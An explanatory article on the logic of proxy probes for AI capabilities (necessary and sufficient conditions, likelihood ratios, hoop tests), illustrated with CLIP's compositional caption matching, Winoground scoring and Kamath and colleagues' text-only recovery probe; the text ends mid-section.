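# Necessary and Sufficient Conditions in Proxy Probes of Model Capability, with Examples from Multimodal Models

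## Probes, target capabilities and how CLIP matches text to images

Researchers often want to know whether an AI model has a capability that is hard to test directly. A direct test may need data that nobody has, cost too much, or, when the capability is dangerous, be risky to run. Researchers commonly test the model for something related that is easier to measure, and use the result to infer whether it has the capability of interest. The strength of that inference depends on whether a model could have the capability and still fail the easier test, and whether it could pass the easier test without having the capability.

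Models that handle both images and text provide some of the clearest examples. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) opens with a request, posted on Twitter by the researcher Mark Riedl, for a picture of a penguin on Mars in a spacesuit, walking a robot dog next to Santa Claus. Testing directly whether a model can match that caption to the right picture requires both the picture and a near miss, such as one in which Santa is the robot, because otherwise a model that only recognises penguins would pass. Photographs of either scene are unlikely to exist. An image generator could draw both, but someone would have to check, for every item in the test, that it put the robot parts on the right character. Kamath and colleagues instead use a text-only recovery probe, which is a decoder trained to rebuild a caption from the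 model's internal summary of it.

In this example, matching captions to pictures is the *target capability*, the ability researchers want to assess. Rebuilding the caption is a *proxy probe*, a test of something else that they use to draw conclusions about the target capability.

### Linear probes

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on the internals of neural networks. Each layer of a network represents the input as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed reading those vectors with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that does little more than take weighted sums of the numbers. The researcher freezes the model, runs labelled inputs through it and records the vector h that each produces at some layer. The probe then computes softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for each possible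 label, and training adjusts only W and b to make the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers because probing leaves the model unchanged.

In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, for example, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026) feed a model descriptions such as "blue cylinder and red cube" and train one probe to predict the cube's colour, another to predict the cylinder's, and so on for each object. No colour-object pair appears in both the training data and the test data, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising pairs.

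*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports that researchers usually take high accuracy on held-out inputs to mean that the information is in the vector, and low accuracy to mean that it is absent or that the model cannot use it. Researchers prefer linear classifiers because a more powerful probe might compute the answer itself from information that the network never used for that purpose.

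A linear probe becomes a proxy probe when someone uses its result to argue about what the model can do. Many proxy probes are not linear. The recovery probe uses a text generator as its decoder, and other proxy tests don't examine the model's internals.

### How CLIP scores a caption against an image

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. It takes an image and a caption and returns one number for how well they fit. It has two separate networks, a text encoder and an image encoder (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*).

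The text encoder splits the caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker at each end. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then updates each token's vector over a series of layers, using information from the tokens before it. By the last layer, the vector at the closing marker can contain information from any part of the caption. CLIP keeps only that vector and applies a linear projection to it. The result, called the caption's *pooled embedding*, is the only information about the caption that the encoder passes on. It has 512 numbers in one common version of CLIP and 768 in a larger one, however long or complex the caption is.

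The image encoder does much the same with a picture. In the versions that use a vision transformer, it cuts the picture into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a *patch token*. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains this step in detail. The patch tokens exchange information over many layers, and one extra token, which has no patch of its own, collects a summary of the whole picture. CLIP projects that summary into the same space as the caption embeddings and does not use the patch tokens after that.

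To compare the two embeddings, CLIP scales each to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum is their *cosine similarity*. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Neither encoder has access to the other's input, so CLIP compares the image and caption only through this sum.

What makes the score meaningful is *contrastive training*. Take a batch of N images, each with its own caption, and compute all N × N similarities. Write sᵢⱼ for the similarity between image i and caption j. For each image i, the training loss is

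−log [ exp(k·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(k·sᵢⱼ) ],

where k is a scaling factor that the model learns along with everything else. The loss is small when the image's own caption scores well above all the others in the batch. A second loss does the same for each caption across the N images, and training minimises the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768, so each caption competed with 32,767 others.

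CLIP's developers first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching whole captions to images. This matters for any test that requires recovering a caption's exact words, because the contrastive objective puts no direct pressure on an embedding to carry more information than it needs to distinguish its caption from the others in the batch.

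Models with this two-part structure are called dual encoders, and they remain widely used. *LARE* (2026) describes them as the dominant approach to finding images from text, and developers still release new ones, such as *Clipstral* (2026). They are attractive because they make search fast. A search engine can embed billions of images once and store the vectors, so each query requires only one new text embedding and a fast comparison.

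### Generative vision-language models

A generative vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and generates text in reply. Most also start with a vision encoder, often one trained contrastively, like CLIP's, but they differ from CLIP in how much of the encoder's output they pass on. A *connector*, typically a small two-layer network, converts the patch tokens into vectors of the size the language model takes as input. The language model then processes a single stream in which, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) puts it, "some tokens are vision tokens while others remain text", and predicts its answer one token at a time.

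*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compares the two designs on equal terms, because the generative model LLaVA-1.5 uses a frozen CLIP image encoder. The encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches. CLIP uses a single summary vector from the encoder, while LLaVA-1.5 uses all 576 patch tokens.

The details vary. In Qwen3-VL, an open-weight family from Alibaba, the connector merges each square of four neighbouring visual features into one token. The model also takes features from three different depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), so that visual information enters at several points. A few models have no separate vision encoder at all. They feed lightly processed patches straight into the language model, a design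 whose costs Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measure in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*

A generative model of this kind differs from CLIP in two ways that matter for probing. It keeps the words of the caption as separate tokens instead of pooling them into one embedding. Its language model also processes words and image patches together, so it can use the part of the picture that a given word concerns, whereas CLIP reduces the picture to one vector before using any caption.

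A generative model does not output a cosine similarity, so Li and colleagues get a matching score by asking it whether the figure shows what the caption describes. They request a yes or no answer and use the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the score.

### Compositional captions

A caption is *compositional* when its meaning depends on how its parts fit together as well as on what the parts are. For example, "a cat chasing a dog" and "a dog chasing a cat" contain the same words but describe different scenes, because the word order determines who does what to whom. The arrangement of words can also determine which colour belongs to which object ("red cube and blue sphere" versus "blue cube and red sphere") and which object is to the left of the other.

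A *bag of words* is a representation that records which words occur but not their order, so it is identical for the two chasing captions. If CLIP's text encoder worked that way, both captions would have the same pooled embedding and would get the same score with every image, regardless of the image encoder.

Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, states the general version. Let v be the image embedding and t₁ and t₂ the embeddings of the two captions. The gap between their scores is v·t₁ − v·t₂ = v·(t₁ − t₂), and because v has length 1, this gap cannot exceed the distance between t₁ and t₂. Two captions whose embeddings are close together therefore get similar scores with any image.

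Contrastive training does little to separate such captions. In a random batch, the wrong captions for an image of "a cat chasing a dog" are about things like kitchens and football matches, and a model can rule out nearly all of them by recognising a cat and a dog. Lo proves, for a simplified form of the loss, that the most a model can gain by attaching attributes to the right objects is roughly proportional to how often captions with the same words appear as wrong alternatives. Such alternatives are very rare in data from the open web.

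### Scoring two images against two captions

Researchers test compositional matching directly by deliberately including competing captions that are otherwise rare. For *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had experts assemble 400 test items, each with two images and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, and each fits one of the images. Thrush and colleagues call this a probing task, but it measures matching itself, so it is a direct test when matching is the target capability.

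The model scores all four combinations. Here is an item with invented scores:

| | "a cat chasing a dog" | "a dog chasing a cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Image A (the cat is chasing) | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Image B (the dog is chasing) | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The *text score* measures whether the model picks the right caption for each image. It compares numbers within a row, and the item counts as correct only if both rows are right. Here both are, because 0.31 is higher than 0.30 and 0.27 is higher than 0.26, so the text score is 1. The *image score* measures whether the model picks the right image for each caption, so it compares numbers within a column. The first column is right, but in the second the wrong image scores higher, 0.30 to 0.27, so the image score is 0. Image A fits any caption about cats, dogs and chasing slightly better than image B does, and this difference is larger than the one word order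 makes. Two photographs can differ in many ways besides who is chasing whom, so the image score is likely to be harder for a model with a weak grasp of word order.

Papers use these names inconsistently. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) swaps them, and Li and colleagues mostly report the text score as "pair accuracy".

Suppose a model guesses, giving each of the four combinations an independent random score. Each row is then right with probability 1/2. The two rows share no numbers, so they are independent, and both are right with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The same goes for the columns, so chance is 25% for the text score and 25% for the image score. The chance of getting both on the same item (the *group score*) is 1/6 rather than 1/16, because the rows and columns use the same four numbers. The two correct combinations must have the top two scores, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible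 orderings.

A model can have an image score well below 25% without having learned to prefer the wrong matches. If it is nearly insensitive to word order, its embeddings of the two captions are almost identical, so both captions favour the same image and the image score is close to zero. The same model gets half of the individual comparisons right, which looks like guessing. The 25% figure assumes that the model's four scores are unrelated, but a bag-of-words model's scores are strongly related.

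The scoring rule also helps define the target capability. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) argues that the group score is too strict and proposes counting an item as correct when the two right combinations have a higher total than the two wrong ones. Chance under that rule is 50%. The item in the table passes, by 0.58 to 0.56, although it fails the image score and therefore the group score.

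## What necessary and sufficient conditions say about a test

The inference from a proxy probe to a target capability rests on a conditional, a statement of the form "if p, then q". *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) uses a lottery as an example: if someone has won, they have a ticket. Having a ticket is necessary for winning, because nobody wins without one, but not sufficient, because most people with a ticket lose.

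Suppose Anna's friends want to know whether she has won. If they learn that she has no ticket, they know she hasn't. If they learn that she has one, they still don't know whether she won. If they learn that she didn't win, they can't tell whether she had a ticket.

### The two conditionals

For a probe, let C stand for "the model has the capability" and P for "the model passes the probe". Passing is *necessary* for the capability when this conditional holds for every model:

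if C, then P.

Passing is *sufficient* when the converse holds:

if P, then C.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* describes what it calls the standard theory, on which "if p, q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Each of the two conditionals therefore rules out one combination and allows the other three.

| | Passes the probe | Fails the probe |
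|---|---|---|
| **Has the capability** | possible | excluded if passing is necessary |
| **Lacks the capability** | excluded if passing is sufficient | possible |

A conditional is equivalent to its *contrapositive*, which swaps the two halves and negates both. The contrapositive of "if C, then P" is "if not P, then not C". This justifies a rule-out, because it means that a model that fails a necessary probe lacks the capability. A rule-in needs the other conditional, "if P, then C".

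People make two mistakes with a necessary condition. One, affirming the consequent, is to infer the capability from a pass. The other, denying the antecedent, is to infer that a model without the capability must fail the probe. For example, someone who knows that a model confuses "a cat chasing a dog" with "a dog chasing a cat" might conclude that its text encoder has lost the word order, when the fault could be in the image encoder. Both mistakes assume that the bottom-left cell of the table is empty, which is true only if passing is also sufficient for the capability. Kamath and colleagues describe text-only recoverability as "necessary (but not sufficient)", so by their account a recovered caption doesn't show that the model can match it to a picture.

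The standard theory also has the odd consequence that any true statement is a necessary condition for every other statement, so "if elephants have four legs, the sun is made of gas" comes out true. Something similar can happen with probes. If none of the models in a study has the capability, then no capable model has failed the probe, and "if C, then P" holds across the whole sample. It would also hold for an unrelated probe, such as a spelling test. A sample supports a claim of necessity only if it includes capable models, which could have failed the probe but didn't.

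The conditional also doesn't show which fact explains the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is "If Audrey wins the race, we will celebrate." The absence of a celebration is evidence that Audrey lost, but it didn't cause her to lose. In the same way, a decoder's failure to rebuild a caption doesn't cause the model to match the caption to the wrong picture. If the inference is sound, something missing from the embedding causes both. Training a better decoder might raise the probe score, but it wouldn't change how the model matches captions to pictures.

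### Why a list of necessary conditions is rarely sufficient

A researcher who has one necessary condition for a capability might hope to add others until together they guarantee it. This works for squares. Swartz lists seven necessary conditions, including exactly four sides, sides of equal length and equal angles, and any figure that meets all seven is a square. Without the condition about angles, the list would no longer guarantee a square, because a rhombus can meet the other six.

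Listing conditions until they are jointly sufficient doesn't work for hearing music from a Walkman, the portable cassette player. Swartz takes this example from a philosophy textbook that lists five conditions, such as good batteries and plugged-in earphones, as jointly sufficient. His students quickly found more. The listener must not be deaf, the tape must not be at the end of the reel, and the listener must not die between pressing the button and the start of the music. Swartz sees no practical limit to the list's length.

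Capabilities, unlike squares, have no definition that settles when a list of necessary conditions is complete. For a dual encoder such as CLIP to match a caption to a picture, the text embedding must carry the relevant detail, the image embedding must carry it too, and the two must be arranged so that their cosine similarity responds to it. Nobody has shown that these three conditions are sufficient together. A longer list is still useful for ruling capabilities out, because a model that fails any one necessary condition lacks the capability.

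### Sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios

Researchers can seldom guarantee that no capable model will ever fail a probe. Doctors have the same difficulty with diagnostic tests, and the measures they use carry over if "capable" takes the place of "ill" and a pass takes the place of a positive result:

- **Sensitivity** is P(pass | capable), the probability that a capable model passes.
- **Specificity** is P(fail | not capable), the probability that an incapable model fails.

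A strictly necessary probe has a sensitivity of 1, and a strictly sufficient one has a specificity of 1.

Neither number is quite what a researcher wants. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, makes the point about doctors, who need the probability that a patient with a positive result is ill and often mistake sensitivity for it. Getting from one to the other takes Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and

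odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the result is for a capable model and for an incapable one:

- for a pass, sensitivity / (1 − specificity);
- for a fail, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

Here is an invented example with 200 models.

| Invented counts | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Not capable | 64 | 96 | 160 |
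| Total | 102 | 98 | 200 |

The sensitivity is 38/40 = 0.95 and the specificity is 96/160 = 0.60. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, for a pass and 0.05/0.60, or about 0.08, for a fail. Before the probe, the odds that a given model is capable are 40 to 160, or a 20% probability. A pass raises this probability to 38/102, about 37%, and a fail lowers it to 2/98, about 2%. So this probe is good for ruling the capability out but poor for ruling it in.

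As a rough guide, *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* counts a likelihood ratio above 10 or below 0.1 as large and often conclusive. By that guide, a fail here is strong evidence that the model is incapable. But the conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Suppose 160 of the 200 models are capable and the probe is as good as before. Then 8 capable and 24 incapable models fail, so a model that fails still has a 25% chance of being capable.

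Habibzadeh shows how large this effect can be, using a blood test for prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.93. If 80% of the 80-year-old men who come to a clinic have the disease, one who tests positive has about a 98% probability of having it. A 25-year-old who tests positive has a probability of less than 5%, assuming his probability before the test was 0.5%.

Medical students learn the mnemonic SNOUT: a *S*ensitive test, when *N*egative, rules *OUT* the disease. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* objects that sensitivity alone doesn't justify this inference. For example, if a probe passes 95% of models at random, its sensitivity is 0.95, but its specificity is only 0.05. The likelihood ratio of a fail is then 0.05/0.05 = 1, so failing the probe is no evidence that a model lacks the capability.

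*Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, by the philosopher Sober, explains that the argument "if X, then Y; not Y; therefore not X" is valid, but stops working when "then Y" becomes "then probably Y". In one of its examples, taken from the statistician Richard Royall, someone draws a white ball from one of two urns without knowing which urn it is. In the first urn 2% of the balls are white, and in the second 0.0001% are. A white ball would be a surprising draw from the first urn, yet it is strong evidence for that urn, because it is 20,000 times more probable there than in the second. Likewise, a failed probe isn't necessarily evidence that a model lacks a capability, even if capable models rarely fail. If capable models fail 5% of the time and incapable ones only 1% of the time, perhaps because the incapable ones have memorised the answers, a fail makes the capability *more* likely.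 If passing is strictly necessary for the capability, the sensitivity is exactly 1, and the likelihood ratio of a fail is zero (provided that some incapable models do fail). A fail then rules out the capability whatever the starting odds.

The two fallacies are also less serious when the reasoning is probabilistic. *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents* (Godden and Zenker, 2015) reviews recent work that defends both as reasonable, though not conclusive, ways to argue, and disputes that defence. A pass on a necessary probe has a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − specificity), so it raises the odds of the capability whenever some incapable models fail. How far it raises them depends entirely on the specificity. "If C, then P" does not give the specificity, so someone has to measure how often incapable models pass.

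These measurements may not carry over when researchers calibrate a probe on one family of models and then use it on another. Medical tests carry the same risk. Habibzadeh reports that a review covering 416 studies found lower specificity where the disease was more common, with almost no change in sensitivity, although in theory neither depends on how common the disease is.

### An upper bound on accuracy

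The same logic applies to the individual items in a test, and there it gives a numerical prediction. Suppose the probe recovers the needed information for a share r of the items. Suppose also that a model can solve an item only if the probe recovers it, and otherwise has to guess, with probability g of being right. On the recovered items its accuracy is at most 1. On the rest, a share 1 − r, its accuracy is g. Its expected accuracy over the whole test is therefore at most

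r + (1 − r)g.

Suppose a test has 400 items, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and a probe recovers 40% of the items. The model can solve at most the 160 recovered items plus about a quarter of the other 240, which makes 220 in total, or 55%. It could do much worse, because recovery isn't sufficient for solving an item.

The bound can also count against the assumption of necessity. If the model's accuracy is A, rearranging gives

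r ≥ (A − g)/(1 − g).

A model that scored 70% on this test would need r to be at least 0.6, but the probe recovered only 0.4. Luck could explain a score of 57% or 58%, since the number of correct guesses among the 240 items has a standard deviation of about 6.7, but 70% is far outside that range. Either the model solved items that the probe couldn't recover, or it guessed correctly more than 25% of the time.

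The choice of g therefore needs care. When a test shows one picture with two captions, a model can often beat 50% by choosing the more plausible caption without using the picture, so setting g to 0.5 would make the bound too low. When a model scores below chance, as it can on Winoground's image score, the bound still holds but is looser than it needs to be. A high guessing rate also makes the bound less useful. With r = 0.4 and g = 0.5, the ceiling is already 70%.

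Guessing also produces correct answers on items that the probe failed to recover. In the example with 220 correct answers, 60 of them, or 27%, are on such items, even though the example assumes that recovery is necessary. These answers are evidence against necessity only if the success rate on the unrecovered items is clearly higher than guessing can produce.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists use a similar classification in process tracing, a method for studying evidence about single historical cases. *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (Van Evera, 1997) classifies a test by the prediction it checks. A prediction is *certain* if it must come true whenever the hypothesis is true, and *unique* if no other known explanation predicts the same thing. When the hypothesis is that a model has some capability, certainty corresponds to high sensitivity and uniqueness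 to high specificity.

| Test | Certain? | Unique? | If passed | If failed | Van Evera's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | yes | no | little support | hypothesis eliminated | Was the accused in the state on the day of the murder? |
| Smoking gun | no | yes | strong support | little damage | Was the suspect holding a smoking gun just after the shooting? |
| Doubly decisive | yes | yes | strong support | hypothesis eliminated | Does the bank's camera show the suspect's face? |
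| Straw in the wind | no | no | slight support | slight damage | Is there a written record of Hitler ordering the Holocaust? |

The last example shows why failing a weak test settles little. No such written order exists, yet historians agree that Hitler gave the order.

Researchers use a hoop test to rule a capability out, and the text-only recovery probe is meant as one. A smoking-gun probe is usually a harder task than the target. For example, a model that reliably multiplies ten-digit numbers can almost certainly multiply three-digit ones, but a model that fails at ten digits may still manage three. Doubly decisive proxies are rare, because a test that capable models always pass and incapable ones always fail is nearly as good as measuring the capability itself. Many benchmark scores are straws in the wind, because they only tend to rise with a capability.

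Hoop tests also differ in how much support a pass gives. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, notes that a hoop test is trivial if its condition is always present, and that passing gives real support when the condition is rare. His example is the claim that women have high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If they do, female literacy and survival rates should be fairly high there. Few poor regions have such rates, so finding them in Kerala supports the claim. The likelihood ratio of a pass measures this support. If every capable model passes, the ratio is about 1.1 (1/0.9) when 90% of incapable models also pass, and 20 (1/0.05) when only 5% do.

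A probe that demands more than the capability requires is no longer a hoop test, so harder probes are not always better. Van Evera warns about "hyper-strong" tests, which a true hypothesis can fail because something else masks the effect it predicts. For example, a recovery probe that requires every word of a caption to be right could fail a model over a plural ending, even if the embedding clearly encodes who is chasing whom.

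Whether a test is a hoop test can depend on what the researcher already believes. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a suspect named Simpson is timid and the murder was savage. If a timid man could never commit such a murder, Simpson fails a hoop test and is cleared. If a timid man is only unlikely to commit one, Simpson's timidity is a straw in the wind and he remains a suspect. The two cases differ only in the generalisation about timid men. For a proxy probe, the corresponding generalisation is that every capable model passes.

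### Necessary for which systems?

"Every capable model" can cover a wide or narrow range of models. Swartz notes that batteries are only usually necessary for a Walkman, because it can also run from a mains adapter. Every Walkman does need some source of power. Claims about AI models vary in the same way, and it helps to distinguish three scopes.

Some conditions are necessary for any possible system. For example, no system can reliably tell which picture goes with "a cat chasing a dog" and which with "a dog chasing a cat" unless it has access to something that distinguishes the captions. This follows from the task, so we don't need an experiment to establish it. But the condition rules out very little, because it doesn't specify where or in what form the system holds the information.

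A model with CLIP's architecture must give two captions different embeddings to match both correctly, however it was trained, because it scores a caption only through its pooled embedding. This isn't a necessary condition for a generative model such as LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't pool the caption. Kamath and colleagues therefore limit their claim to contrastive models.

A layer can be necessary for a capability in one trained model but not in another with the same architecture. For example, one model might identify who is chasing whom at a certain layer and lose the ability when researchers disable that layer, while another model, trained from different random starting weights, might do this elsewhere. Researchers can't tell from the architecture alone whether a layer is necessary. They have to intervene on the trained model itself, and the result may no longer hold after further training.

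Failing a probe rules out a capability only in models that need to pass the probe to have that capability. If this is true of only one trained model, its failure is no evidence about the next version. If it is true of an architecture, any model of that design that fails lacks the capability, but a model with another route from input to answer may fail and still have it.

A single argument can also combine different kinds of claims. The argument for the text-only recovery probe has two steps. First, if CLIP can match a pair of captions correctly, their embeddings must differ. Second, if the embeddings differ in the relevant way, the trained decoder will rebuild the captions correctly. CLIP's architecture guarantees the first step, but the second depends on how good the decoder is, which only experiments can show.

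## The text-only recovery probe and its validation on images

Kamath and colleagues built the text-only recovery probe to measure how much of a caption a contrastive model's pooled embedding keeps. To check that its results apply to matching images with captions, they also collected a smaller set of images and tested whether the model fails to match the captions that the probe fails to rebuild.

### Rebuilding captions from their embeddings

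The text-only test uses CompPrompts, a set of 18,100 captions arranged from simple to compositional. The simplest name a single object, others add a property to the object, and the most complex describe several objects interacting.

The decoder is T5-large, a pretrained language model from Google that normally generates text from other text. Here it gets a caption's pooled embedding t instead, and predicts the caption y₁, y₂, …, y_L one token at a time. The probability it gives to the whole caption is

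p(y₁ | t) × p(y₂ | y₁, t) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_L₋₁, t),

and training raises this probability for the true caption. The training captions come from CC3M (Conceptual Captions), a collection of about three million images from the web with their captions. The probe ignores the images. The text encoder stays frozen, so training can only make the decoder better at reading the embeddings it gets.

Kamath and colleagues score the result by exact match, which means that a reconstruction counts only if it reproduces the caption word for word.

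A decoder of this kind has also learned what captions are usually like. Suppose an embedding records that a caption contains "dog", "cat" and "chasing" but not their order. The decoder might output "a dog chasing a cat" because dogs chase cats more often than the reverse. That would be right if this was the original caption, but wrong if the original was "a cat chasing a dog". A deterministic decoder cannot rebuild two different captions from identical embeddings, so getting both captions of a pair right, rather than just one, proves that their embeddings differ.

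Kamath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five text encoders. The average exact-match rate on CompPrompts ranged from 13.2% for the encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller version of CLIP, to 41.6% for SBERT. CLIP's encoder did badly on captions involving relationships between objects, counting, negation, or which attribute belongs to which object.

SBERT is a sentence encoder trained only on text. It has no image encoder and can't match a caption to a picture, yet it had the best recovery rate of the five. It clearly passed a necessary test without having the capability. Ranking encoders by recovery therefore doesn't show how well they would work in a vision-language model.

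The low scores might arise because a single vector can't hold a compositional caption. To test this, Kamath and colleagues trained a proof-of-concept encoder that also compresses each caption into one vector, and its recovery rate was 92.9%. A single vector can therefore hold nearly all of these captions, so CLIP must lose information for some other reason, such as a training objective that seldom rewards keeping the details. This result doesn't show whether the decoder was strong enough to read everything in CLIP's own embeddings, because CLIP's encoder wasn't trained for reconstruction.

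### Checking the probe against pictures

The image test uses ControlledImCaps, which has 600 pairs of images. Each image has its own caption, and the two captions in a pair differ by one word. Kamath and colleagues score the pairs with Winoground's text score and image score. A model earns a point on the text score only if it picks the right caption for both images, and on the image score only if it picks the right image for both captions.

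Unlike the two captions of a Winoground item, which contain the same words, the captions in most ControlledImCaps pairs differ by a word. The text encoder only has to keep that word to distinguish them, so even a bag-of-words encoder can tell "a dog on the left" from "a dog on the right".

For CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP, Kamath and colleagues compared the probe and the matching test pair by pair:

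| Reconstruction by the probe | Image score was zero | Text score was zero |
|---|---|---|
| Failed on at least one of the two captions | 96% | 83% |
| Succeeded on both captions | 59% | 47% |

The probe behaved as a good hoop test should. When it failed, the model almost never picked the right image for both captions, and even when it succeeded, the model got the images wrong more often than not.

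Kamath and colleagues draw a cautious conclusion from this, saying that their results "suggest" that recoverability is necessary.

### Estimating the likelihood ratios

The percentages in the table show how often the model succeeds when the probe passes and when it fails. Calculating likelihood ratios from them also requires the model's overall success rate, and filling in the counts requires the share of pairs on which the probe failed. We can estimate that share from the model's mean image score, 35%. Kamath and colleagues do not report the back-calculation below, which assumes that ControlledImCaps has 100 pairs of each caption type, so that the mean over types is also the mean over pairs.

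Let f be the share of pairs with a failed reconstruction. The model succeeds on 4% of those pairs and on 41% of the rest, so

0.04f + 0.41(1 − f) = 0.35,

which gives f = 0.06/0.37, or about 16%. Applied to 600 pairs, this produces the following counts.

| Estimated counts | Both captions rebuilt | At least one not rebuilt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image score 1 | 206 | 4 | 210 |
| Image score 0 | 297 | 93 | 390 |
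| Total | 503 | 97 | 600 |

Before the probe, the model's odds of success on a given pair are 210 to 390, or 0.54. After a fail they drop to 4 to 93, or 0.043, about 0.08 times the original odds. After a pass they rise to 206 to 297, or 0.69, only about 1.3 times the original. The chance of success falls from 35% to 4% after a fail and rises to 41% after a pass.

Of the 390 pairs that ViT-L/14 got wrong (the bottom row), 297 had two correctly rebuilt captions. So roughly three quarters of its matching failures happened even though the probe could recover everything the captions said. If repairing the text encoder made the 97 pairs without two correctly rebuilt captions do as well as the rest, the image score would rise from 35% to about 41%. On these numbers the text encoder is a bottleneck, as in the paper's title, but a much larger share of this model's failures has another cause. One candidate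 is the way the model compares images with captions. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, kept several models' encoders frozen and raised their average group scores on a synthetic test from 1–9% to 25–56% by comparing parts of the image with phrases of the caption.

The estimate of f is rough. Rounding in the published percentages could put it anywhere between about 14% and 19%. The same calculation with the text score gives about 13%, although the true share must be the same, because whether the probe rebuilds a caption doesn't depend on how the matching is scored. On the text score, a fail multiplies the odds by about 0.2 and a pass by about 1.2, so the contrast between them is weaker but still present.

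The estimate also implies that the probe rebuilt both captions for about 84% of the pairs. None of the five text encoders Kamath and colleagues compared averaged more than 41.6% on CompPrompts, even for single captions. Either the captions in ControlledImCaps are much easier to rebuild, or the comparison with images used a more lenient definition of failure. In both cases, it would be a mistake to treat a recovery rate from CompPrompts as the rate on the image pairs.

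### Why 25% is the wrong baseline

A contrastive model that has lost the difference between two captions doesn't produce independent scores, so the 4% on pairs with a failed reconstruction shouldn't be judged against the 25% that independent random scores would give.

Let v₁ and v₂ be the embeddings of the two images, and t₁ and t₂ those of their captions. The image score is 1 only if both of these hold:

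v₁·t₁ > v₂·t₁ and v₂·t₂ > v₁·t₂.

Suppose that the text encoder gives both captions the same vector t. The conditions become

v₁·t > v₂·t and v₂·t > v₁·t,

which contradict each other. The image score is zero, however good the image encoder is. The text score is zero as well, because it would require v₁·t to be greater than itself. For pairs with identical text embeddings, the right baseline is 0%.

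Real encoders rarely give two different captions exactly the same vector, so it helps to know what happens when the vectors are merely close. The two conditions for the image score say that the difference v₁ − v₂ has a positive product with t₁ and a negative product with t₂. Suppose that the image encoder supplies nothing useful, so that v₁ − v₂ points in a random direction. The directions that satisfy both conditions form a wedge whose angle equals θ, the angle between t₁ and t₂. The probability of an image score of 1 by luck is therefore

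θ / 360°.

25% of the pairs get an image score of 1 by luck only if the two caption embeddings are at right angles. Captions that differ by one word usually have embeddings that are much closer together. If their cosine similarity is 0.97, the angle is about 14° and the rate is only 4%.

Kamath and colleagues found this success rate after failed reconstructions. The few pairs that the model got right although the probe had failed could therefore all be luck and need not be counterexamples to necessity.

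The formula also explains much of the difference between the image and text scores. For the text score, the images and captions swap places, and the probability of succeeding by luck is the angle between the two image embeddings divided by 360°. Two photographs usually differ in more ways than two captions with one changed word, so this angle is usually larger and success by luck is more likely. After failed reconstructions, ViT-L/14 had a text score of 1 on 17% of the pairs, compared with 4% for the image score.

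Winoground shows the same pattern. Thrush and colleagues measured a text score of 30.75% and an image score of 10.5% for CLIP ViT-B/32. Some items use two photographs from the same series, typically with the same people and similar backgrounds and lighting. Their image embeddings should be close together, so chance should raise the text score less. On those items, CLIP's text score was 8.7% and its image score was zero.

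The baseline also affects how successes should be interpreted. ViT-L/14 succeeded on 41% of the pairs with two rebuilt captions. If guessing succeeded on 25% of pairs, the model would need to have solved only about 21% of them, since it could have guessed the rest of its correct answers. That figure rises to about 39% if guessing succeeded on only 4%.

### Left, right and adjectives

Kamath and colleagues' appendix reports results by caption type. Two results stand out for RoBERTa-CLIP, a CLIP-style model whose text encoder starts from RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text.

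| Type of caption | CompPrompts captions rebuilt | Image score | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, on the left or on the right | 92.3% | 1 | 10 |
| Adjectives | 17% | 80 | 87 |

In the left/right case, the probe passes and the model fails almost completely. Guessing doesn't explain the 92.3% recovery rate. If "left" and "right" are equally common, a decoder that could read everything in the embedding except the side would be correct about half the time. By the accuracy bound, a rate of 92.3% means the side was readable in at least 85% of the captions. Yet the model picked the correct image for both captions in about one pair out of 100.

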